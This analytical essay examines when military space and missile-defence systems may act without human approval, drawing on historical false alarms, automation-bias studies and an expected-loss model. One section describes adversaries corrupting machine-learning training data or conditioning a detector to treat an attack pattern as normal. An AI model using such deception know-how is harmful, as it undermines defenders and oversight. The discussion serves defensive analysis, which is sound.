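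It is still unclear how the simulation reached the live displays. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says that someone inadvertently fed test data into the working computers. But Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander, says that his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after four months of tests, and leaves open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would need to test software on the live system.

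A faulty chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

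Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the satellites and radars had reported nothing, the numbers on the display did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different information. On 6 June the same error recurred while NORAD was trying to find its source. GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference that day, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, says that officers kept the response below that level.

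Some of the officers' checks could have been automated. NORAD later added programs that compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also gave its staff a display of the messages they were sending, which they previously could not see.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missile launches, one after another. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the satellite Cosmos 1382 was viewing the missile fields in Montana from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to keep natural light out of the sensors. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high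 clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. The paper presents this explanation as a guess, but press accounts collected by the National Security Archive say that a later investigation also blamed sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he believed nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellite system, and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. His reasoning about the five missiles was right that night, but a machine programmed to ignore small attacks would be dangerous, because the attacks that Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop might well involve only a few missiles.

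### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

Nobody was trying to fool the system in these cases. An opponent could deliberately create false data much more convincing than the scattered twos of June 1980. The simulation of November 1979 was harder to dismiss than those twos, since it had presumably been designed to look like an attack. An opponent could also send obvious nonsense first and attack while the defenders were looking for the fault. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

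Machine learning gives an opponent more ways to mislead a system. In a 2026 policy paper on military AI, ARI, an American advocacy group, warns of "data poisoning", which means corrupting the examples a model learns from, and of inputs designed to mislead a finished model. A country might not need access to the defender's computers to corrupt the data. It could fly the same kind of harmless approach past a satellite for years, until the defender's software treated the pattern as normal, and then use that pattern for an attack.

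An opponent might also deceive the method that Buitrago Montenegro used in other ways, although the study does not cover deception. The method sets each satellite's threshold from that satellite's own earlier behaviour, so a satellite that fired its engines often enough would make later burns look ordinary. Several burns between two sets of data appear as one, and the sets for Cosmos 2612 were usually eight hours apart. According to the study, an abrupt change in a satellite's orientation or exposed area, which alters its air drag, could also resemble a small manoeuvre. An opponent could use such a change to trigger a false alarm.

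Software can also fail without any deception if conditions differ from those in its training data. ARI's example is an image recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany. The problem is greater in space because there are so few real attacks to learn from that developers have to use simulations, which tend to be cleaner than real data. When Buitrago Montenegro tested the revised rules on seven synthetic encounters, the rules gave the right answer every time. But the encounters had less noise than real data, so the test checked the logic of the rules, not how often real errors would cause wrong answers. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features* reports that its classifier maintained its performance without the information that only a simulator could supply, which removes one unrealistic advantage.

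ARI contrasts learned models with older military software, whose behaviour engineers can in principle trace. The difference is real, but two failures of older systems make it look smaller. The Soviet satellites failed in their first year of service under an unusual alignment of Sun and clouds, and NORAD's investigators could never reproduce the failure of November 1979.

### When a second sensor helps

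The best defence against false alarms is to require agreement between sensors that fail for different reasons. American missile warning has long combined infrared satellites, which detect the heat of an engine, with radars, which detect the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble an engine in infrared, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

Suppose the machine in the earlier illustration may give an alarm only if two sensors agree, and each sensor alone has the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, both flag a harmless approach only 0.04 percent of the time (2 percent of 2 percent). The price is that they both detect only about 90 percent of attacks instead of 95. Now suppose instead that half of the harmless events that fool one sensor also fool the other, while the detection rate stays at 90 percent. Most of the benefit disappears:

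| Share of approaches that are hostile | Real alarms, one sensor | Real alarms, two independent sensors | Real alarms, two sensors sharing half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 0.9% |

Sensors make the same mistake when they observe the same misleading thing in the same way. Two infrared satellites viewing a cloud from the same shallow angle could both mistake it for a launch. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently recognised this, because the next year it began using a satellite in geostationary orbit as a backup. At any moment, at least one of the two viewing angles would be free of reflections.

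Errors also coincide when separate sensors feed the same computer, or when separate screens show the same computer's output. In November 1979, screens at three command posts showed the same false attack, but their agreement was not evidence of a real one because all three displays came from NORAD. In June 1980, the officers could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from some of the satellites and radars. An onboard system would similarly need access to sensor data that bypasses its main processor, or a single fault there could make all its sensors seem to agree.

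Extra sensors help much less with revealing a satellite's intent than with confirming its position and transmissions. Readings from a radar, a telescope and a radio receiver might all agree on where Cosmos 2612 was and what it was transmitting, but they could be the same whether it was an inspector or an attacker waiting to act.

The second sensor may also report too late to help against a rising missile. Ground radars would detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites did, but a space-based interceptor may have to be fired within 75 seconds of the missile's launch. A boost-phase defence would therefore have to check one infrared satellite against another with a different viewing angle. This would help prevent the system from mistaking reflected sunlight for a missile, but it would not catch an error in software that both satellites use.

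## What a human approver or supervisor adds

When two sensors share faulty software, a person may be the only independent check. How well she can catch an error depends on whether she has information the machine lacks and time to use it.

A human approver may contribute outside knowledge. An officer guarding the missile warning satellite might remember that the approaching spacecraft's owner announced an inspection flight last month, or she might telephone the owner and ask. Petrov's belief about how a nuclear war would start was this kind of knowledge. She can apply what she already knows in seconds, but getting an answer takes minutes over a line set up beforehand, and hours or days through diplomats.

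An officer may also doubt the data. To do so, she needs to see the readings behind the system's output, preferably with readings from another source, and to know how the system tends to fail. The officers who dismissed the false warning of June 1980 could compare several sources, and it still took them some minutes. If the screen shows only the label "missile", an officer may distrust the system in general but has no grounds for rejecting that particular alarm.

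Moral and legal judgement covers how sure one must be before risking lives, who else might get hurt, and whether the law allows the act. A commander and her lawyers can settle much of this in advance, over weeks. During an attack, someone still has to notice if the situation is one the commander and lawyers did not anticipate. That requires facts about the target and its surroundings, and probably at least a minute or two of thought.

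Holding an officer accountable for a decision to fire does not delay the firing, because she is questioned afterwards. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had the information and the time to decide otherwise.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, but the crew decided what each aircraft was and whether to fire at it. For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's computers.

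The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member queried it by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that prompts an aircraft to transmit a code. He left the equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He read a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, which may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

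The crew now expected an F-14. When the aircraft was within about 15 nautical miles, a sailor began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The airliner never descended, and his own screen would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what he expects. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him, and the large display the captain was watching could not show altitude.

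Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. When his adviser wanted to fire at 20 nautical miles, he sensibly waited because the ship had picked up no fighter radar. But during the delay he mainly received false reports that the aircraft was descending. Five days earlier, the naval task force had sent its ships a timetable that listed the flight, but this did not save the airliner, which left 27 minutes late.

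Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was doubtful, because the aircraft would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label.

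The Aegis computers had the right altitude and code for the aircraft, but identifying its type was the crew's job. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do that. The inquiry therefore does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this.

An automatic system might have fired too. The airliner really did come from an airfield with military aircraft, fly towards the ship and ignore its warnings, so a program designed to fire on those signs would have made the same mistake even with perfect data.

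Having people in charge did not lead to punishment, and Fogarty recommended none. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the secretary of defence withdrew it after Crowe advised against it. Having people in charge did not produce a reliable account of events either. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving. Investigators needed the ship's recordings to correct him.

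### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had mistaken for missiles. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them when it began an ordinary descent.

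Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF did not respond, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery could have queried the aircraft in a simpler IFF mode but had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace.

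The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. They fired on the Tornado, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. According to the British inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). The computer apparently misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, since the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, lists one error of each kind. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

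The board called the Patriots' operating protocol "largely automatic", which would suit heavy missile attacks. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriots shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, yet on these figures two of the eleven targets they fired at were friendly. This is the base-rate problem again, and it occurred even though a human operator was supposed to catch the errors.

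Patriot crews were poorly placed to catch the system's errors. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. These give officers little basis for questioning the conclusions.

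The Vincennes crew had accurate data but let their expectations override it, and they might not have shot down the airliner if they had relied more on the machine. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a wrong classification and almost nothing to compare it with, and the aircraft might have survived if they had waited.

### Experiments on automation bias

Two disasters can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice *automation bias*, and the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine *algorithm aversion*.

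Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most background.

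These differences are modest, and they reflect how often people switched, whether or not switching was a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting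 for differences such as practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The figure for cadets is based on 516 trials, nearly as many as the 524 or so easy rounds with AI advice that the experiment's design would have given 236 cadets. The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

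The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still going on. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, because test results ought to affect how far an operator trusts a machine.

But the experiment cannot show that military training made the cadets more careful. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52, although the adjusted estimates account for this. No lives depended on the answers, and the experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice. A satellite's supervisor could also make an error of omission, doing nothing during a real attack because the machine raised no alarm.

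More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a satellite's software correctly dismisses thousands of harmless approaches, its supervisors will gradually come to think that checking its decisions is unnecessary.

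### Can supervision be more than a rubber stamp?

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". Adding a person does not make a machine safe, and may burden the people whose work the machine was meant to ease. Her example is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

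The example of carrier launches is convincing for routine satellite control but less so for recognising an attack. Launches are frequent and their success is easy to see, so the Navy has plenty of evidence that the computer does better than the pilot. Nobody has comparable evidence about attacks in orbit. Kahn does not propose removing people, but she wants armed forces to improve training, testing and doctrine instead of treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself.

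Cowen and Williams think good design can keep supervisors alert (*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, 2021). They prefer "management by consent", which keeps a human in the loop, to "management by exception", which puts one on the loop. The display they propose would show the steps of the machine's decision and make the operator criticise them and consider alternatives. It would also warn her when the automation was compensating for a growing fault, so that a failure would not surprise her. Regular drills with rare, critical events would counter boredom.

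They make an exception when there is almost no time available. They work for Monterey Technologies, a company in this line of business. They propose a way to test their ideas but report no results.

The official inquiries partly support them. Crowe recommended that the large Aegis display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which might have exposed the false reports. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. But the crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked codes and data links, which no display could have supplied.

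Specifying how long the human has to decide resolves much of the disagreement. During a slow approach in geosynchronous orbit, an officer has hours to question the data and contact the owner, so her consent can be informed. In a boost-phase defence she might have 30 seconds, half of what the Patriot crew had. Giving her a veto would take less time than requiring her consent, but it would put her in the passive role that encourages automation bias. Armed forces could test whether such a veto is useful by inserting known errors into drills and counting how many the operators catch.

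### Moving judgement upstream

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-moment overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct a military machine. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat may involve a white van, and who judge a particular van by its movements, its timing and whether it departs from local habits. If these cues are regular enough to guide a person, Santoro argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldiers are relying on intuition, under stress and with incomplete information, he does not think that intuition is a sound basis for deciding who lives or dies.

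Every system has to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of harming the innocent, and Santoro wants people with political and legal responsibility to decide how before deployment.

One can write that choice as a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an approach is hostile, *M* the harm done by a missed attack, and *F* the harm done by responding to a false alarm. If the response would stop the attack, responding is better than waiting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

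If a government decides that losing the warning satellite would be 99 times as bad as a wasted dodge, the satellite should dodge whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 percent. If the government also decides that shooting at a harmless spacecraft would be nine times as bad as losing the satellite, the satellite should shoot only when that chance exceeds 90 percent. The alarm in the earlier example, where one approach in 100 was hostile, had a 32 percent chance of being real, which would justify a dodge but not a shot. Somebody has to decide the values of *M* and *F* because no sensor can measure them, and a government can do that more carefully in a month than an officer can in 30 seconds.

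Santoro would keep people involved during operations too, but to watch for signs that the whole system was failing rather than to review each shot. This would suit a defence that makes many decisions. In 2003, for example, eleven days passed between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18, so there was time to look for a wider fault. It would help less in space, where there might be only one real engagement.

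He also answers the objection that combat is too varied for a model to learn. He asks why one person under pressure would do better in a situation that is too new for a system trained on extensive data. The question is fair when both have the same information. But his case against overrides is about an operator who knows no more than the system, so it doesn't apply to an officer who has just heard from the other satellite's owner.

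The Tornado case is awkward for the proposal because people made many of the mistakes before the crew saw anything on their screen. They had already chosen the broad missile criteria, written the self-defence rules and designed the training. A bad setting can affect every battery that uses it, whereas an officer's bad judgement may spoil only one engagement. But engineers can look for bad settings in peacetime. They could have tested the Patriot computer on recordings of friendly aircraft descending towards a base with their IFF switched off, and counted how many it classified as missiles.

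If people exercise judgement before a system operates rather than while it operates, responsibility has to shift to that earlier stage too. Armed forces already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy the system. An engineer who followed proper procedures would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored a known fault. To apply these distinctions, the organisation would need to record who chose each setting, what evidence they had, and which warnings they received.

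## Which decisions to hand to the machine: the case for and against

Whoever sets a machine's thresholds in advance must also decide which actions it may take without human approval. Several American officials and contractors want to allow many. Their opponents mostly accept that machines are faster, but doubt that the speed is worth the errors that come with it.

### The advocates

Kelly Hammett heads the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, which develops and buys equipment for the US Space Force. In December 2024 he ranked automation first among the technologies the United States needs for superiority in space, as Hadley reported in *Space Force Testing AI Automation* (2025). Hammett said satellites would have to respond on their own when they detected that someone was about to destroy, attack or threaten them. "We can't have men in the loop responding to those things," he said, because of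 their speed and scale.

Scale is the stronger half of this argument. Each operator has more and more satellites to look after. An official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said automation had cut one crew from 17 people to three, who operate a whole constellation. Hammett also pointed to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which have made thousands of automated protective manoeuvres. Those manoeuvres are good evidence that software can plan and carry out many escape burns, but weaker evidence that it can recognise an attack, because an attacker, unlike a piece of debris, can change orbit and try to look harmless.

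The software that Hammett's office is flying on experimental satellites leaves more control with operators than he describes. The program, R2C2, plans a series of manoeuvres and lets an operator compare several versions, but the operator still chooses one and orders the satellite to carry it out. Hammett's list of triggers also needs careful definition, because a satellite that responded only when someone was about to destroy it would seldom act, while one that responded to every threat might react to many of the close approaches that spacecraft already make to each other.

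In SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Patrick Biltgen, vice president for space AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, calls the human "the weak point in the loop". He thinks some scenarios may need a "full auto mode", provided it first undergoes proper verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification suits the real task). At another event, which Defense One covered, he argued that distracted supervisors could make a good automatic system less safe. His nightmare is a junior officer alone on Christmas Eve with a big red button that turns off the country's defences. That scenario is exaggerated, but a tired person with a veto can disable a defence as easily as correct it.

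Biltgen's condition is hard to meet because engineers can't verify a system against requirements that nobody has written. At the SpaceNews event, he also said that Golden Dome's requirements were still undefined, and asked whether it was meant to protect the homeland, serve tactical uses, or stop hypersonic weapons over the ocean. Scientific American points out that space-based interceptors don't yet exist as an operational system either.

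General Guetlein said in August 2026 that the programme aimed to let commanders choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). AI would combine data from many kinds of sensor, pick the best weapon for each threat and assess the damage afterwards. Commanders would move towards full automation as the fight sped up.

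An adjustable setting is sensible because the right level of automation depends on the situation. But Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what changes the setting. An opponent could stage a burst of activity to push the system into automatic mode and let it make an embarrassing mistake. It could also appear calm until it attacked.

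Other supporters of automation differ on how much control to hand over. In *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025), Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, says that command and control for Golden Dome must be fully autonomous. Dan Wald, director of AI at Booz Allen, would keep human supervisors. In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), he describes moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, which would cut the number needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". Booz Allen holds one of the contracts to prototype interceptors, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

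Another argument for handing decisions to machines is competition. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, warns that adversaries may let machines complete the whole cycle from observing to acting. A country that insists on human review would then be much slower. It concedes that the argument is hardest to accept for physical weapons, and makes its case first for cyber operations, where lives are less directly at stake.

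Waiting can kill people. In January 2024, an attack drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Gopalaswamy and Dant attribute this to a failure to tell the two drones apart, which advocates of speed tend to overlook. A faster weapon would have helped only if it could distinguish them, and otherwise it might have shot down the friendly drone.

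### The opponents

ARI agrees with advocates that the case for autonomy is strongest when a machine has lost contact with its operators. The objection from error is that nobody can then recall the machine if it misjudges. ARI concludes that the argument for autonomy and the argument against fully autonomous lethal action rest on the same facts.

*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an algorithm in an Air Force trial produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a human. But some of the plans would not have worked, including one that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force took this as a reason to keep a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

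In planning, at least, the two sides could compromise by having an officer check the algorithm's plan. The algorithm was 96 times as fast, so she could spend several minutes looking for mistakes like the cloudy-weather one and still finish well ahead. She would lose that advantage if she redid the whole plan by hand. Dave Prakash, Booz Allen's director of AI governance, makes this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in '23; Now It's Looking to Automate Ops* (2025) and adds that trust has to build gradually. An experiment at Nellis, which Siegel describes in *In the Seat*, divided the work this way. Software prepared options across several domains, and the commander with the authority to decide chose among them.

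Engineers can limit errors by giving AI a narrower job. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) recommends using AI as modules in a larger system that doesn't depend on their output alone, because the failure of a module that everything else relies on could bring down the whole defence. Once the system has confirmed a launch and identified the missile, other technologies are probably better than AI at calculating its path.

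ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The exemption would probably cover boost-phase interception, where the time for a human decision is shortest. The rule might not cover an attack on a satellite, since nobody is on board and the attack may not count as lethal. Five seconds is also hardly enough time for a person to work out whether an engagement is justified, even though it is enough to press a button.

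One objection is that accountability is lost because everyone has an excuse after a mistaken shot. The duty officer didn't decide to fire, and the commander who wrote the standing order never saw the target. This is a real danger, though the Vincennes case shows that a human decision to fire doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable either. A signed order would at least identify who gave permission, whatever that person's legal responsibility turned out to be.

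### A rule for comparing the machine with a person

The two sides disagree partly about how much harm each kind of mistake causes and how often it happens. Multiplying harm by frequency for each kind of mistake, then adding the results, gives the *expected loss* of an arrangement. A machine should be allowed to act without approval if its expected loss is smaller than that of waiting for a person.

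The machine in the earlier example observes 10,000 close approaches, 100 of them hostile. It misses five attacks and responds to 198 harmless approaches. Suppose a missed attack causes 100 units of harm and a needless dodge causes 1. The missed attacks then cause 500 units of harm and the needless dodges cause 198, for a total of 698, or about 0.07 per approach.

Now suppose a person has to approve each response. She also misses 5 percent of attacks, but she mistakes only 0.5 percent of harmless approaches for attacks, perhaps because she can telephone the other satellite's owner. However, she answers in time in only 30 percent of cases, and if she is late, there is no response. She is therefore in time for 30 of the 100 attacks and recognises 95 percent of those, or 28.5. The other 71.5 attacks add 7,150 to her total. She is also in time for 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless approaches and wrongly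 responds to 0.5 percent of them, which adds about 15. Her total is about 7,165, or 0.72 per approach, ten times the machine's.

The result reverses if the response is to shoot and each false alarm destroys a harmless satellite, a loss of 1,000. The machine's 198 false alarms then add up to a loss of 198,000, which brings its average loss to 19.9, compared with 2.2 for the person.

| Per 10,000 approaches | Machine acts alone | Person must approve | Nobody responds |
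|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed or answered too late | 5 | 71.5 | 100 |
| Harmless approaches that draw a response | 198 | 15 | 0 |
| Average loss if a false alarm costs 1 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Average loss if a false alarm costs 1,000 | 19.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The better of the two options, machine or person, must also do better than never shooting, which is shown in the last column. If a false alarm costs 1,000, never shooting is better than letting even the person shoot on this evidence. Only about two-thirds of the alarms she acts on are real, and at these costs a shot makes sense only if the probability that the alarm is real is above 91 percent.

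In symbols, *b* is again the base rate, *d* and *f* are the machine's detection and false-alarm rates, and *M* and *F* are the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. The person's corresponding rates are *d′* and *f′*, and she answers in time in a share *t* of cases. The expected losses per approach are:

- machine: *b*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fF*
- person: *b*(1 − *td′*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*tf′F*
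- nobody: *bM*

Setting these equal in pairs gives the false-alarm costs at which the best choice changes. With a missed attack still costing 100, they depend heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of approaches that are hostile | Machine is best if a false alarm costs less than | Person is best up to | No response is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 36 | 192 | 192 |
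| 1 in 10 | 399 | 2,111 | 2,111 |

In quiet times, when perhaps one approach in 10,000 is hostile, this machine shouldn't even dodge by itself, because it would waste too much fuel avoiding harmless approaches. In a crisis, when one in ten is hostile, it should dodge by itself and might be allowed to do more. This supports Guetlein's adjustable setting. But even in a crisis, a person should decide whether to take a shot if the harm from a mistake is rated at 1,000, and a mistaken shot would probably do more harm then than in peacetime.

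The person's speed matters as much as her judgement. If one approach in 100 is hostile and she always responds in time, her loss from dodging decisions falls to about 0.055, slightly below the machine's. To match the machine, she must respond in time in about 98 percent of cases. That is realistic when a spacecraft drifts closer over a day, but not when one attacks from a few kilometres away. If the radio link is down, she can never respond in time, so requiring her approval means the satellite does nothing. The machine is then the better choice as long as the loss from a false alarm is below 48. A lost link is therefore a good reason to let a satellite dodge without approval, but not to let it shoot.

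Human supervision gives limited protection. Suppose the machine acts unless a person stops it, and she has time to intervene in 30 percent of cases. In those cases, she stops three-quarters of its false alarms but also wrongly stops 5 percent of its correct responses. If a false shot counts as a loss of 1,000, supervision reduces the average loss only from 19.9 to 15.4, because most of the mistakes happen before she can intervene.

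Israel's Home Front Command already delegates a decision in a way that passes this test. A radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds, with no human in the chain. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend it as a model for Golden Dome because the Israelis wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. They are right about the preparation, but a false shot in orbit destroys something rather than sending people to a shelter for a while, as a false siren does, and nobody has thousands of real attacks in space to rehearse against.

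All the numbers in this model are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. The model also assumes that a timely response always works, but a missile that can steer may still hit a satellite that dodges in time. An opponent who studies the machine's triggers can change its error rates. The model treats each approach as independent, although identical software on a hundred satellites could make the same mistake on all of them in one night. It leaves out less drastic responses, such as closing a camera's shutter or asking the owner a question. It also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, when that harm depends on what the other side does next. A government may also refuse to accept a small chance of a catastrophe even if the average looks favourable.

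### Escalation between automated systems

The other side may have machines too. In September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States has space control weapons in orbit. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, no American official had said this so plainly before.

In a hypothetical encounter, a Chinese inspection satellite comes within 20 km of an American warning satellite, which dodges as programmed. The burn happens to take it towards a second Chinese satellite, whose program classifies the movement as a hostile approach and jams the American satellite's command link. The American program treats jamming during a close approach as the start of an attack, and jams back. Commanders on each side approved all the rules their own satellites followed, and would describe those rules as defensive.

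Strategists distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a false alarm or a stuck thruster. Inadvertent escalation starts when someone acts on purpose without realising how threatening the act will look to the other side. Automated systems can produce both, and can combine them, as when one side's deliberate response to a false alarm sets off the other side's defences.

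The length of such a chain depends on how likely each response is to provoke another. If that probability is *q*, the average chain has 1/(1 − *q*) responses, counting the first. The average is 1.25 responses when *q* is 20 percent and ten when it is 90 percent. If each machine takes two seconds to respond, a chain of ten lasts 20 seconds and ends before a supervisor who needs a minute to understand the display knows what is happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes escalation that nobody wanted.

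Orbital mechanics limits this danger, because satellites leave their old paths too slowly to respond to each other's manoeuvres within seconds. People usually have time to intervene between burns. Jamming, lasers and cyber attacks have no such delay, so automated electronic retaliation is more dangerous than one might expect given that its effects are reversible.

The evidence from wargames is thin. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how autonomous systems affect deterrence. It found that machine decisions can lead to inadvertent escalation, according to a summary that Bookbot reprints. The reasons include speed, differences between how machines and people understand, and armed forces' inexperience with such systems. DefenceTalk lists a related finding, that deterrence used to depend on people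 understanding other people and now involves additional kinds of understanding. Presumably a commander must now guess how the other side's machine will interpret her move, and how her own will interpret the reply. The team evidently considered the matter unsettled, since it recommended more wargames with additional scenarios.

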